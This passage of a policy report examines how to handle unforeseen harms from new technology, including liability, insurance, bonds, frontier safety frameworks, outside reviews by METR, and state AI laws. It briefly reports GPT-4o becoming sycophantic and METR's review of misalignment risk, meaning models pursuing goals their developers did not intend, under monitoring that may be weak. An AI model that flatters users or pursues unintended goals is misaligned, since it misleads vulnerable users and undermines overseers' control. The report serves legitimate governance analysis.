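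The patient numbers are less reassuring. If none of the first 500 patients had a serious reaction, the true rate could still be as high as about 6 in 1,000, by the earlier reasoning about rare harms. Acne treatments also tend to take weeks to work, so if patients signed up quickly, the 500th could arrive before the first 100 knew whether their skin had improved. Loosening review only after both 500 patients and three months, and only if the results were good, would avoid this timing problem. The city could set similar conditions for extending its tool from one district to the next.

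Only the company and two state offices are parties to Utah's agreement, so patients have no say in whether it continues. Doctors have also complained of being left out. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter objecting that the state had not consulted the board about an earlier pilot, in which another company's AI renews prescriptions. The state replied the next day in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026), pointing to the physicians who review the AI's decisions and promising to involve the board more.

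### Follow-up that comes late or never

Drug regulation has a much longer record of promised follow-up. The FDA often approves a drug on the understanding that the company will run further studies, because trials before approval are too small or too short to settle every question. In 2017 Steven Woloshin and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* on 614 such studies of drugs approved in 2009 and 2010. Five to six years after approval, companies had completed just over half of them and had not started about a fifth.

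The delays matter most for drugs with accelerated approval, which the FDA grants on early signs of benefit, such as a shrinking tumour. The company must then run a trial to confirm that patients do better. In 2022 the inspector general of the US health department counted 278 of these approvals since 1992. Of these, 104 had incomplete confirming trials, and 35 of those had at least one trial past its original completion date.

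Makena, an injection meant to prevent premature birth, received accelerated approval in 2011. Results from a larger trial, reported in 2019, showed that it did not work. The FDA withdrew its approval in 2023, after doctors had been able to prescribe it for twelve years.

Many promised drug studies do get done, so these promises have some value. But a drug generally stays on sale while a study is late, and its maker may have little reason to hurry. Congress addressed part of this problem in 2022 by letting the FDA require that a confirming trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval. The city could likewise refuse to launch its tool until the baseline was complete and the logs were working.

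An expiry date would make the vendor and the city bear the consequences of delay, because the tool would stop if the promised evaluation did not arrive. But the threat is credible only if the city can manage without the tool. If the city has dismissed most of its investigators, the panel will probably renew a tool it knows little about rather than leave applicants with nobody to process their claims.

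### Harms that would still get through

Monitoring can detect harm only after the tool has harmed someone. If the tool's true rate of wrongful flags were 8%, it would wrongly flag about 80 people in the first batch of 1,000 before anyone paused it. Starting in one district limits how many people the tool can wrongly flag. For harm that nobody can undo, like the loss of a flat, the city needs a rule that protects even the first applicant, such as paying the rent while a file is under investigation.

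Some harms are spread too thinly to set off a trigger. If the tool makes every applicant wait two days longer, the delay does not add to the count of wrongful flags. Other people may hear about the investigations and decide not to apply, so they appear in neither that count nor the count of applicants. If people with complicated incomes are the most likely to stay away, the tool's error rate could even improve, because it would process fewer of the cases it tends to get wrong. To notice that people are staying away, the city would have to compare the number of applications with an estimate of how many households qualify.

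The city may also never measure what happens to applicants after they leave the benefits office. In the housing project that Kim and colleagues studied, an employee who was going to use the tool wanted concrete information about its later effects but had no way to get it. The city's investigators would have the same problem unless someone arranged, before launch, to contact a sample of applicants a year later and ask where they were living.

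## Can liability, insurance or bonds make up for missing foresight?

A rule about who pays for harm can cover more than a trigger, which only catches harm that somebody thought to count. The city and its vendor could agree before launch that the vendor will compensate any applicant the fraud tool harms, and leave a court to judge the harm after it happens. Nobody would have to list the ways the tool might go wrong. Such a rule is also supposed to prevent harm by giving the vendor a financial reason to be careful, but it is less clear that this works for harm nobody expects.

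Whether a vendor must pay for harm that nobody could have foreseen depends largely on which liability rule applies. Under strict liability, whoever causes an accident pays for it, however careful they were, so the vendor would have to pay. Under the more common negligence rule, they pay only if they took too little care. The vendor would usually win such a case, because no reasonable vendor would have guarded against an effect that nobody could have foreseen. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, points out in *Liability for Accidents* (2008) that a court applying strict liability has to observe only the harm, while under negligence it must also work out how much care was appropriate.

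### Lawsuits afterwards or safety rules beforehand

Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), which a law journal published the following year, names four considerations in choosing between liability and regulation. Applied to the city, they point in different directions:

| Consideration | Liability works better if | The city's fraud tool |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the risk | Firms know more than the regulator | The vendor knows the tool best, but not its effects after long use |
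| Ability to pay | The injurer's assets cover the harm it might do | The city can probably pay, but a small vendor may not be able to |
| Chance of a lawsuit | Victims can tell who harmed them | Many applicants won't know that a tool flagged them |
| Administrative cost | Accidents are rare, since legal costs arise only after one | A case may cost more than the applicant lost |

Lawsuits are an expensive way to compensate people. Shavell cites estimates that legal and other costs come to a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives. He therefore thinks the main justification for liability has to be that it makes people more careful.

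Suppose a vendor's product has a 5% chance each year of causing 100 million of harm, and a precaution costing 2 million a year would cut that chance to 1%. The precaution would reduce expected harm from 5 million to 1 million a year, a saving of twice its cost. But if the vendor has only 10 million in assets, it can't pay more than that. The precaution would then reduce its expected payments from 0.5 million to 0.1 million a year, a saving of only 0.4 million, so the vendor skips it.

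Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, expresses this as a formula. A firm chooses the amount *x* to spend on care that makes this sum as small as possible:

*x* + *p*(*x*) × *q* × min(*h*, *y*)

Here *p*(*x*) is the chance of an accident at that level of spending, *q* is the chance that victims sue, and min(*h*, *y*) is either the harm or the firm's assets, whichever is smaller. Society would want the firm to minimise *x* + *p*(*x*) × *h*. The two sums are the same only if victims always sue and the firm can pay in full. In the example, the firm's decision changes as follows:

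| Firm's assets | Chance that victims sue | Saving in expected payments | Does it spend 2 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 100% | 0.4 million | No |
| 60 million | 100% | 2.4 million | Yes |
| 60 million | 50% | 1.2 million | No |
| 200 million | 100% | 4 million | Yes |
| 200 million | 40% | 1.6 million | No |

All these firms know the odds of an accident. Suppose instead that a firm with 200 million wrongly believes the chance is 0.5%, and that the precaution would cut it to 0.1%. It expects the precaution to save only 0.4 million, so it skips it, as the poor firm did. Liability gives a firm a reason to look for risks, but no information about what to look for.

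Shavell extended his model to cover firms that underestimate a risk. A regulator that understands the risk better can correct for this with a safety standard. He concludes that combining a standard with liability is generally best, because the standard makes every firm take some care and liability pushes the more dangerous firms to take more. If firms seldom pay for the harm they do, however, the standard alone has to make them take care. And if neither the firm nor the regulator knows about an effect, as may happen with a technology that nobody has used for long, neither liability nor a standard supplies the missing knowledge.

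### Making the vendor insure

A law could require the vendor to carry insurance for the full 100 million. Trout (2025) reports in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurers typically aim to pay out 40–60% of what they collect. An insurer aiming for 50% would charge the vendor 10 million a year without the precaution and 2 million with it. The precaution would save the vendor 8 million a year in premiums, so even a small firm would want it.

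This works only if the insurer can check whether the vendor took the precaution. If it can't, it has to charge the same price whether or not the vendor did, and the vendor has less reason to take care than it would without insurance, because the insurer now pays for accidents. *Minimum Asset Requirements And Compulsory Liability Insurances* (Shavell, 2004) finds that requiring firms to hold enough assets may then work better than requiring insurance. Either rule can also shut out a small firm whose product is worth having.

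The insurer also has to know or guess the odds of a loss. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, expects insurers facing a new and potentially catastrophic risk to refuse it, exclude most of it, or charge more than 10% of the maximum payout. Technology firms typically pay 0.3–3% of the maximum payout for cover against their professional mistakes. An insurer can also base the price on things it can easily verify, such as a firm's size and industry. That may discourage firms from using a risky product widely, but it doesn't reward them for being careful. Insurers can partly make up for this by refusing cover to firms that lack basic safeguards.

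Insurers' record with earlier surprises is mixed. The NotPetya cyberattack of 2017 caused about $3 billion in insured losses, yet insurers' payouts on cyber policies that year came to only 32.4% of premiums. Life insurers had planned for pandemics and coped fairly well with COVID-19. But insurers that covered businesses for lost trade had not imagined long lockdowns, and some wrongly believed their policies excluded pandemics. Trout concludes that insurers can price a risk they have recognised, even when they are unsure of its size, but fail badly with risks they never imagined.

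Trout would require only the few leading AI developers to buy insurance, with about $2 billion or more of cover each, against specific catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. No developer could use an insurance company that it alone owns. He expects a single specialised insurer to emerge, ideally one the developers own jointly, like the insurer nuclear power companies set up. It would have good reason to fund safety research and search for unfamiliar threats. Trout doubts that anyone would offer much more than $500 million of cover without government pressure. He sees a weaker case for compulsory insurance against small, frequent accidents, because he finds less evidence that firms take too little care to prevent them.

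#### What insurers offer for AI

Many existing policies don't mention AI. Trout found that insurance brokers generally expected these policies to cover the kinds of AI mishap seen by 2025, and courts tend to read ambiguous wording in the customer's favour. But insurers have begun to exclude AI explicitly. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reported 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force in the United States. Insurers whose policies are vetted by state regulators offered no replacement cover. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported that by November exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies, and most businesses had not checked theirs.

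Other insurers have started to sell the cover. *CFC follows Beazley in launching affirmative AI coverage* (McGee, 2026) reports that the British firm CFC added it to an intellectual property policy. Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026) describes a separate policy for American businesses whose AI agents act on their behalf. Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* finds that some British insurers are moving towards explicit cover, while American insurers concentrate on exclusions.

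An exclusion can leave a vendor that looks well insured in the same position as the firm with 10 million, so the city should read the vendor's policy before signing the contract. It should also check the policy's dates, because many professional liability policies cover only claims made while the policy is in force. If the vendor let such a policy lapse in the third year, it would not cover a claim from an applicant who discovered the harm in the fifth.

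### Proving that the tool did it

A firm with plenty of money and insurance still pays nothing if nobody can show that it caused the harm. Courts require this proof for a good reason, which Shavell illustrates with a factory that pollutes an area where people also get cancer from other causes. If the factory had to pay for every case of cancer, it might have to close even though its products were worth more than the harm it did.

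In the earlier example, the fraud tool raises the share of applicants who lose their homes each year from 1% to 1.01%. Out of 10,000 applicants, 101 lose their homes, and 100 of them would have lost them anyway. Each of the 101 has about a 1% chance of being the person the tool harmed. Civil courts usually require proof that the defendant more likely than not caused the harm, so on these figures all 101 would lose if they sued.

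Records of individual cases can show what caused a loss even when the totals can't. Suppose the city's log shows that it held back one tenant's payment for six weeks because of a flag, and that an investigator then cleared her. If her landlord evicted her over those six weeks' rent, a court can trace the eviction to the flag without any statistics. But the city has to keep the log at least until her deadline to sue has passed, and she needs a right to see it. The contract could add that if the log is missing, the city must prove that the flag did not cause her loss. Without such a term, keeping poor records might help the city in court.

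She may still decide that suing isn't worth it. If she lost 8,000 and an expert witness costs 20,000, she will probably give up, even if a check costing 80 would have prevented the mistake. The city and the vendor then have no financial reason to run the check.

### What European law will cover

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Liability for defective products* (2024), reduces some of these difficulties. It makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products. Products now include software, according to *New directive on liability for defective products* (2024), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The directive applies to products that go on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*.

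Claimants must still prove a defect, their damage and a link between the two. But once they make a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. If the technology is complex and proof would be excessively difficult, a claimant need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the court must then presume it (Product Law Perspective, 2026). A company can rebut these presumptions, which gives it a reason to keep good records from the start.

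The directive has a large exception for unforeseen harm. A company can escape liability if scientific and technical knowledge at the time was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. This standard is demanding. A vendor could not use the defence for a fault that a test on old records would have revealed, even if it never ran the test. Knowledge that emerges while the manufacturer still controls the product, for instance through updates, also counts. Countries may abolish the defence, but where it applies, the injured person bears the loss from an effect that nobody could have discovered.

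Claims generally expire ten years after the product goes on the market, or after 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear. DataGuidance, a legal information service, notes that a substantial change through an update or an AI system's continuous learning counts as putting a new product on the market, which restarts the time limit.

The directive would probably not help the city's applicants, because it covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data, but not discrimination or purely financial loss. Someone whose illness worsened because of a defective chatbot might have a claim, but a tenant whose rent arrived late would not.

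A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, might have helped her. It covered negligence claims under national law, including claims against organisations that use AI. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about a high-risk system and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's negligence had caused what the system did. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The tenant now has to rely on her own country's rules of proof.

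### When a state sues instead

Governments can sue when individual victims can't or don't. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of eight American states each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) names the states as Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable so that people would trust it and use it more. They also say ChatGPT reinforces delusions, gives dangerous medical advice and sometimes encourages users to harm themselves or others.

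The states sued under consumer protection laws, accusing OpenAI of misleading people about ChatGPT's safety and failing to disclose known risks. They want penalties, damages and court orders requiring changes to the product. Some also want to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values. OpenAI says it has built age-specific protections, such as parental controls and reminders to take a break, and will keep working with experts to strengthen them.

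A state that sues under consumer protection law avoids part of the problem of causation. To win penalties, it generally has to show that a company deceived the public, but doesn't have to prove that the product caused a particular death. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that claims of this kind had already won $942 million from Meta. Florida sued OpenAI in June, British Columbia followed in September, and there are dozens of private suits.

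The eight states' cases are at an early stage, so they don't yet show how well this approach works against an AI company. They began almost four years after ChatGPT's release, when hundreds of millions of people had already used it. The claim about known risks also depends on what OpenAI knew and when, so it would be of little use against a company that had honestly failed to foresee a harm.

### Higher damages

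If victims seldom sue, a court can make up for it by awarding higher damages to those who do. Shavell's rule is to divide the harm by the chance of a lawsuit. If one harmed applicant in four sues, each one who sues should receive four times her loss. The tenant who lost 8,000 would then stand to win 32,000 and could afford the expert. Higher awards would lead more people to sue, so the multiplier would have to fall over time.

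In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the American law professor Gabriel Weil makes a different case for higher damages. He believes most of the expected harm from advanced AI lies in catastrophes so large that nobody could compensate the victims. A developer has no reason to fear a lawsuit after such a disaster. Weil would therefore add punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss, when a smaller accident shows that a developer risked such a catastrophe.

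Suppose an AI system has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe costing 1 trillion, so the expected harm is 100 million. It also has a 1 in 10 chance of causing a smaller, related accident that ends up in court. To make the developer pay 100 million on average for the risk of catastrophe, the court would have to add 1 billion to its award for the smaller accident. If the chance of catastrophe were really 1 in 1,000, the court would have to add 10 billion.

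Weil's proposal therefore still needs a forecast, but a court can make it later, using evidence from a real accident. That is an advantage, though a court could hardly tell from a single accident whether the chance of something far worse is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000. Many developers also could not pay 10 billion. Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* summarises Weil's fuller plan, which also includes strict liability and compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities.

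Developers might respond to liability by preventing small, embarrassing accidents without reducing the larger danger. Weil accepts this possibility in a discussion of his post *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. He would set the highest damages for the kinds of accident that become rarer only when the risk of catastrophe also falls, so courts would need to know which kinds those are. He acknowledges that American law differs significantly from his proposal, since it generally requires proof of negligence and strictly limits punitive damages.

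Other legal scholars see lawsuits as a way to fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that liability directly addresses the central problem, which is that developers impose risks on other people without paying for them. That is a good reason to make developers pay, but it doesn't help them or the courts estimate how large the risks are.

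### Money held until the evidence comes in

In *A flexible assurance bonding system for improved environmental management* (1990), Costanza and Perrings proposed that companies post a bond before starting activities that might damage the environment. A company would deposit enough to cover the largest harm that experts currently thought possible. It would get the money back, with interest, as it showed that the harm had not happened or would be smaller than feared. If harm did occur, the deposit would pay for repairs and compensation.

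A bond can be based on a worst case, so it doesn't require knowing the odds. Perrings argues in *Environmental Bonds and the Incentive to Research in Activities Involving Uncertain Future Effects* that nobody has a basis for calculating probabilities for an unprecedented activity, and that only research done beforehand can provide information about its effects. A company with money tied up in a bond has a reason to pay for that research.

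Suppose the city and the claimants' panel agree that the fraud tool might, at worst, cause 200 people to lose their homes, and value each loss at 25,000. The vendor would deposit 5 million. If it borrowed the money at 8% and earned 4% on the deposit, the bond would cost it 200,000 a year. The vendor would also have to produce evidence to recover the deposit, whereas in a lawsuit the tenant has to produce it to win, so missing records would hurt the vendor instead of the tenant.

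American regulators already require bonds or similar guarantees from some polluting industries, such as mining. The economist James Boyd reviewed these rules and concluded that they significantly improve deterrence, enforcement and cost recovery, though they could be better designed. But regulators can estimate the cost of cleaning up a mine fairly well, while their estimate of the worst case for an AI system depends on what people can imagine. If nobody thinks of evictions, the bond will be too small. No company could deposit enough to cover the catastrophes that worry Weil.

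Deciding what evidence should release the deposit is also hard. If the vendor had to prove that its tool had caused nobody to lose a home, it might never recover the deposit, because detecting a small rise in evictions could take data on millions of applicants. The city could set a more practical test, such as whether its one-year follow-up found any applicants who had lost their homes because of a delayed payment. Someone other than the city should hold the deposit and judge the result, since a finding that the tool had caused people to lose their homes would embarrass the city as well as the vendor.

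## Do developers of the most capable models keep commitments made in advance?

Developers of the most capable AI models have promised to take precautions against a catastrophe, which no company could deposit enough money to cover. They publish these promises in frontier safety frameworks, which set out what a company will do if a future model turns out to have dangerous abilities. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, companies promised to write these frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that twelve had done so and six had not.

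A framework links a threshold to a test and a safeguard. For example, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sets a threshold in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) for models that could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic tests its models for this ability. For models that may have it, the company plans to keep filters that block dangerous conversations and to protect the model's files from theft. Under some frameworks, developers also commit to stopping training or delaying a release if the safeguards are not ready.

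Under this arrangement, nobody has to predict when a model will become dangerous, because the safeguards are due whenever a model reaches the threshold. They can also apply before anyone is harmed, whereas the city's trigger pauses the fraud tool only after it has wrongly flagged people. A trigger that took effect only after people were harmed would be little use against a weapon that could kill thousands.

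But someone still has to foresee which danger to test for. Questions about biology won't reveal that a model flatters vulnerable people. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become sycophantic, a problem for which the company's framework had no threshold.

### What twelve companies promised

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates developers' risk management, scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores range from 0%, if a framework does not mention the subject, to 100%, if it meets the highest standard.

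| Company | Overall | Identifying risks | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 35% |
| G42 | 24% | 17% | 38% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 12% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 7% | 25% |
| Amazon | 18% | 11% | 21% |
| xAI | 16% | 22% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 14% | 23% |
| Magic | 11% | 12% | 10% |
| Naver | 10% | 7% | 18% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 7% |

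A company that matched the best score any company got on each criterion would get 54%, three times the median of 18%. Most companies could therefore promise much more without devising anything new.

Some of the lowest scores were for commitments to identify previously unknown risks. Nine companies scored 0%, and the other three scored at most 10%. An early version of OpenAI's framework included a dedicated effort to find and add new categories of risk. Meta scored 75% on a related criterion because it plans to add new kinds of risk to its assessments. But it would add them only once a model can carry out a threat from start to finish, which may be late.

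No company scored above 50% on promises to halt development if safeguards fall short. xAI wrote only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" in some circumstances, and nobody can show that a company has broken a promise that says "may". Several companies also measure danger against what competitors' models can do, so if one company lowers its standards, it can become easier for the others to lower theirs.

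The scores measure what companies wrote, and their conduct may be better or worse. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework committed it to sharing test results. Grok 4 also exceeded thresholds for hacking ability in a draft of xAI's framework. The final version, published a month after the model's release, omitted them. Google DeepMind replaced the names of three councils that oversee its safety decisions with the phrase "appropriate governance function". Neither company clearly explained its changes, so outsiders can't tell whether they had learned something or wanted fewer obligations. SaferAI has a possible conflict of interest because it helped G42, which came third, write its framework.

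### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company's statement that its safety levels required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, describes the promise to pause as covering both development and deployment.

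Anthropic (2026) reports that it developed better filters against biological and chemical misuse to comply with the policy, and that it switched on the stricter safeguards in May 2025. On its policy page, the company also lists four shortcomings under the first version, including a round of tests that finished three days late and tests that left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. It judged that all four posed minimal risk.

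A change Anthropic made in May 2025 is harder to assess. Its stricter security standard had not covered theft by "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". On 14 May, the company widened this exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state, and it put the standard into effect that same month. The narrower standard may have been more realistic, but Anthropic made it easier to meet just before having to comply.

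In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the unconditional promise to pause. One reason was that its thresholds were ambiguous in practice. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available.

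This is a serious problem for any trigger based on ability, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic had to drop the promise. When Anthropic was unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold, it had applied the stricter safeguards anyway, and it could have kept doing so.

Competition explains more of why developers fail to keep commitments. Anthropic argues that if one company stopped development while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It adds that a single company may be unable to achieve some of the safeguards planned for later models. For example, the research organisation RAND considers the highest level of security for a model's files "currently not possible".

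Anthropic had recognised in 2023 that it might not manage the later safeguards alone. It hoped that governments would see the danger by then and help to coordinate the industry, but they moved slowly and prioritised competitiveness. The original promise therefore depended on a political forecast that turned out to be wrong, even though it did not require Anthropic to predict when models would become dangerous.

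#### What replaced it

Under the February text, Anthropic commits to delay a highly capable model in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, it will wait until it can contain the risk as well as they have. Neither commitment applies in a close race where even one rival has not contained the risk. A revision in April clarified that the company can still pause whenever it likes.

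The new policy also introduced a public list of safety goals, which Anthropic calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared", and a risk report every three to six months. These reports give outsiders more to examine than before.

Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member who contrasted the flexible approach with being tied to the mast. In the Greek story, Odysseus had his sailors tie him to the mast because he knew the Sirens' song would change his mind. Anthropic, by contrast, could always release itself from its policy, since its own executives proposed changes and its own board approved them.

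Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments. In its defence, Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, and it explained the change at length, which xAI and Google DeepMind had not done. It also revised the policy before it reached the levels it thought might be impossible to handle alone. But a promise gives other people little protection if the company can cancel it before it becomes hard to keep.

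The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, organised a sharper statement against Anthropic in November 2026. According to The Next Web, the statement called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers gave the February decision as one of their reasons. Signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, and the organisers had counted more than 1,000 by 24 November.

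Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had answered similar criticism in October. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei defended the policy change as necessary for flexibility and listed safety measures that had cost the company money, such as strict biological safeguards and a delay to its Mythos model. These examples are evidence that Anthropic sometimes accepts a loss for safety, but they don't show that anyone outside the company could make it do so.

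#### A threshold the company says it has met

The policy also has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In the February text, a model reaches it if it could compress into one year what would take two years at the 2018 to 2024 pace of progress. On 10 November 2026, in an amended filing for its planned share sale, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for accelerated progress. It based this on its overall pace and on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

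Declaring the threshold met based on an expectation is cautious, and it avoids some of the ambiguity in the biological tests. But meeting the threshold now has milder consequences. Under the 2025 version, a model that dramatically accelerated research would have needed stronger safeguards, and Anthropic had promised to pause the training of more capable models if it couldn't provide them. Under the February 2026 version, reaching the threshold requires an outside review if the company removes important information from its public risk report, and leads to a delay only in the two situations that depend on competitors.

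### What an outside reviewer could establish

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has done most of the reviewing so far. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that in Anthropic's first risk report, the section on AI that automates research did not adequately support its conclusion. METR then published an updated review that took account of changes it expected Anthropic to make. A reviewer can therefore get a company to improve its reasoning, at least when the company is willing.

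A second review, on 20 October, covered the August risk report's section on misalignment, the possibility that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of July 2026 was probably low. Their main reason was that the models were not capable enough to cause one, and they gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

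The three METR researchers had seen only Anthropic's internal version of the report, and described their own review as "relatively lightweight". Examples in the internal version that were missing from the public one led them to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than it looked from outside, but they could not inspect the monitoring itself. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but did neither.

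A reviewer who reads only a company's account can't find problems that the company has missed. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the report, points out that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its filters. During that time, even an honest internal report would have described the filters as working.

METR had much more access for its next assessment, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on extensive private data. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR's accompanying *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about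 twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

Readers could check less this time because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, although METR freely published its main conclusions about risk. Anthropic said the information could help other AI developers move faster, which is a plausible safety reason as well as a commercial one. METR listed the kinds of evidence it could not discuss, but readers have to take its word for what that evidence shows.

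On 15 October, three weeks before METR published these findings, Anthropic had announced more continuous access for METR. According to a Japanese news report by Kanehiro Akinai (2026), Anthropic gave six METR staff company computers, desks and nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessors, and kept no veto over their published risk analysis. Amodei had compared such arrangements to regulators placing supervisors inside banks.

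Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison. He argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it has given METR. He also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a building that hosts some of them. His objection about authority is the strongest, because a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. In Bovens's terms, METR can question Anthropic and judge it, but somebody else has to impose any consequences.

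Anthropic has taken one step towards choosing reviewers more independently. Since April 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from the board, has been able to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers the company chooses.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Outside reviewers also need staff who will speak to them. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The two sides gave conflicting accounts, the Associated Press reported that month.

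OpenAI says an investigation found that the three had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. It insists that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak says he was told the problem was the way he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

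Both accounts could be partly true. The researchers may have broken a reasonable rule about confidential information, and their colleagues may still have concluded that it is safer to tell an evaluator less. Stelling and colleagues found that OpenAI's framework mentioned a policy for raising concerns but did not promise to protect staff from retaliation for using it. They also gave all twelve companies 0% for commitments not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings.

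A written agreement between a developer and its evaluator could settle much of this beforehand. It could list what staff may disclose and name someone outside the company's management to decide doubtful cases.

### What the law adds

As Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026, most of these precautions remain voluntary, although a few governments have begun to write some of them into law.

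California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework, follow it, and report serious safety incidents to the state. A company may change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It could therefore drop a promise to pause, but it would have to disclose the change.

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. This definition excludes harm that builds up slowly across millions of users and dangers that nobody could have foreseen.

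Only California's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as violating a framework. The issue arose in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its framework called for. OpenAI maintained that it had complied and that the wording was ambiguous. Anthropic addresses California's requirements in a separate compliance framework, which gives it another way to limit its exposure. Nathan Calvin, a critic quoted by Mowshowitz, says that this document contains nothing binding on models the company uses internally.

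SB 53 also protects employees responsible for assessing the most serious risks if they report a danger to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. It does not list outside evaluators such as METR, so an employee who reported the same danger to METR could not rely on this protection.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after legislators agreed to bring it close to California's law. The final version dropped a proposed ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have to report safety incidents within 72 hours, and a new state office will oversee them. Both state laws could be short-lived, because Anthropic has shared a draft bill with Congress that would override significant parts of state law.

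The European Union goes further. Its rules for developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, although it has postponed its rules on high-risk uses of AI. Developers can show that they comply by signing a voluntary code of practice. Signatories with the most capable models must send their frameworks to the EU's AI Office and look for serious risks beyond the four that the code names. This last requirement is similar to a commitment that nine of the twelve companies had not made at all. A company can refuse to sign, as Meta did, but it must then comply with the law in another way.

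| Arrangement | Who can impose consequences | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | Its executives and board | Delay a model, or change the policy |
| METR's reviews | Nobody directly | METR can publish criticism |
| SB 53, in force | California's attorney general | Seek up to $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | New York's attorney general | Seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
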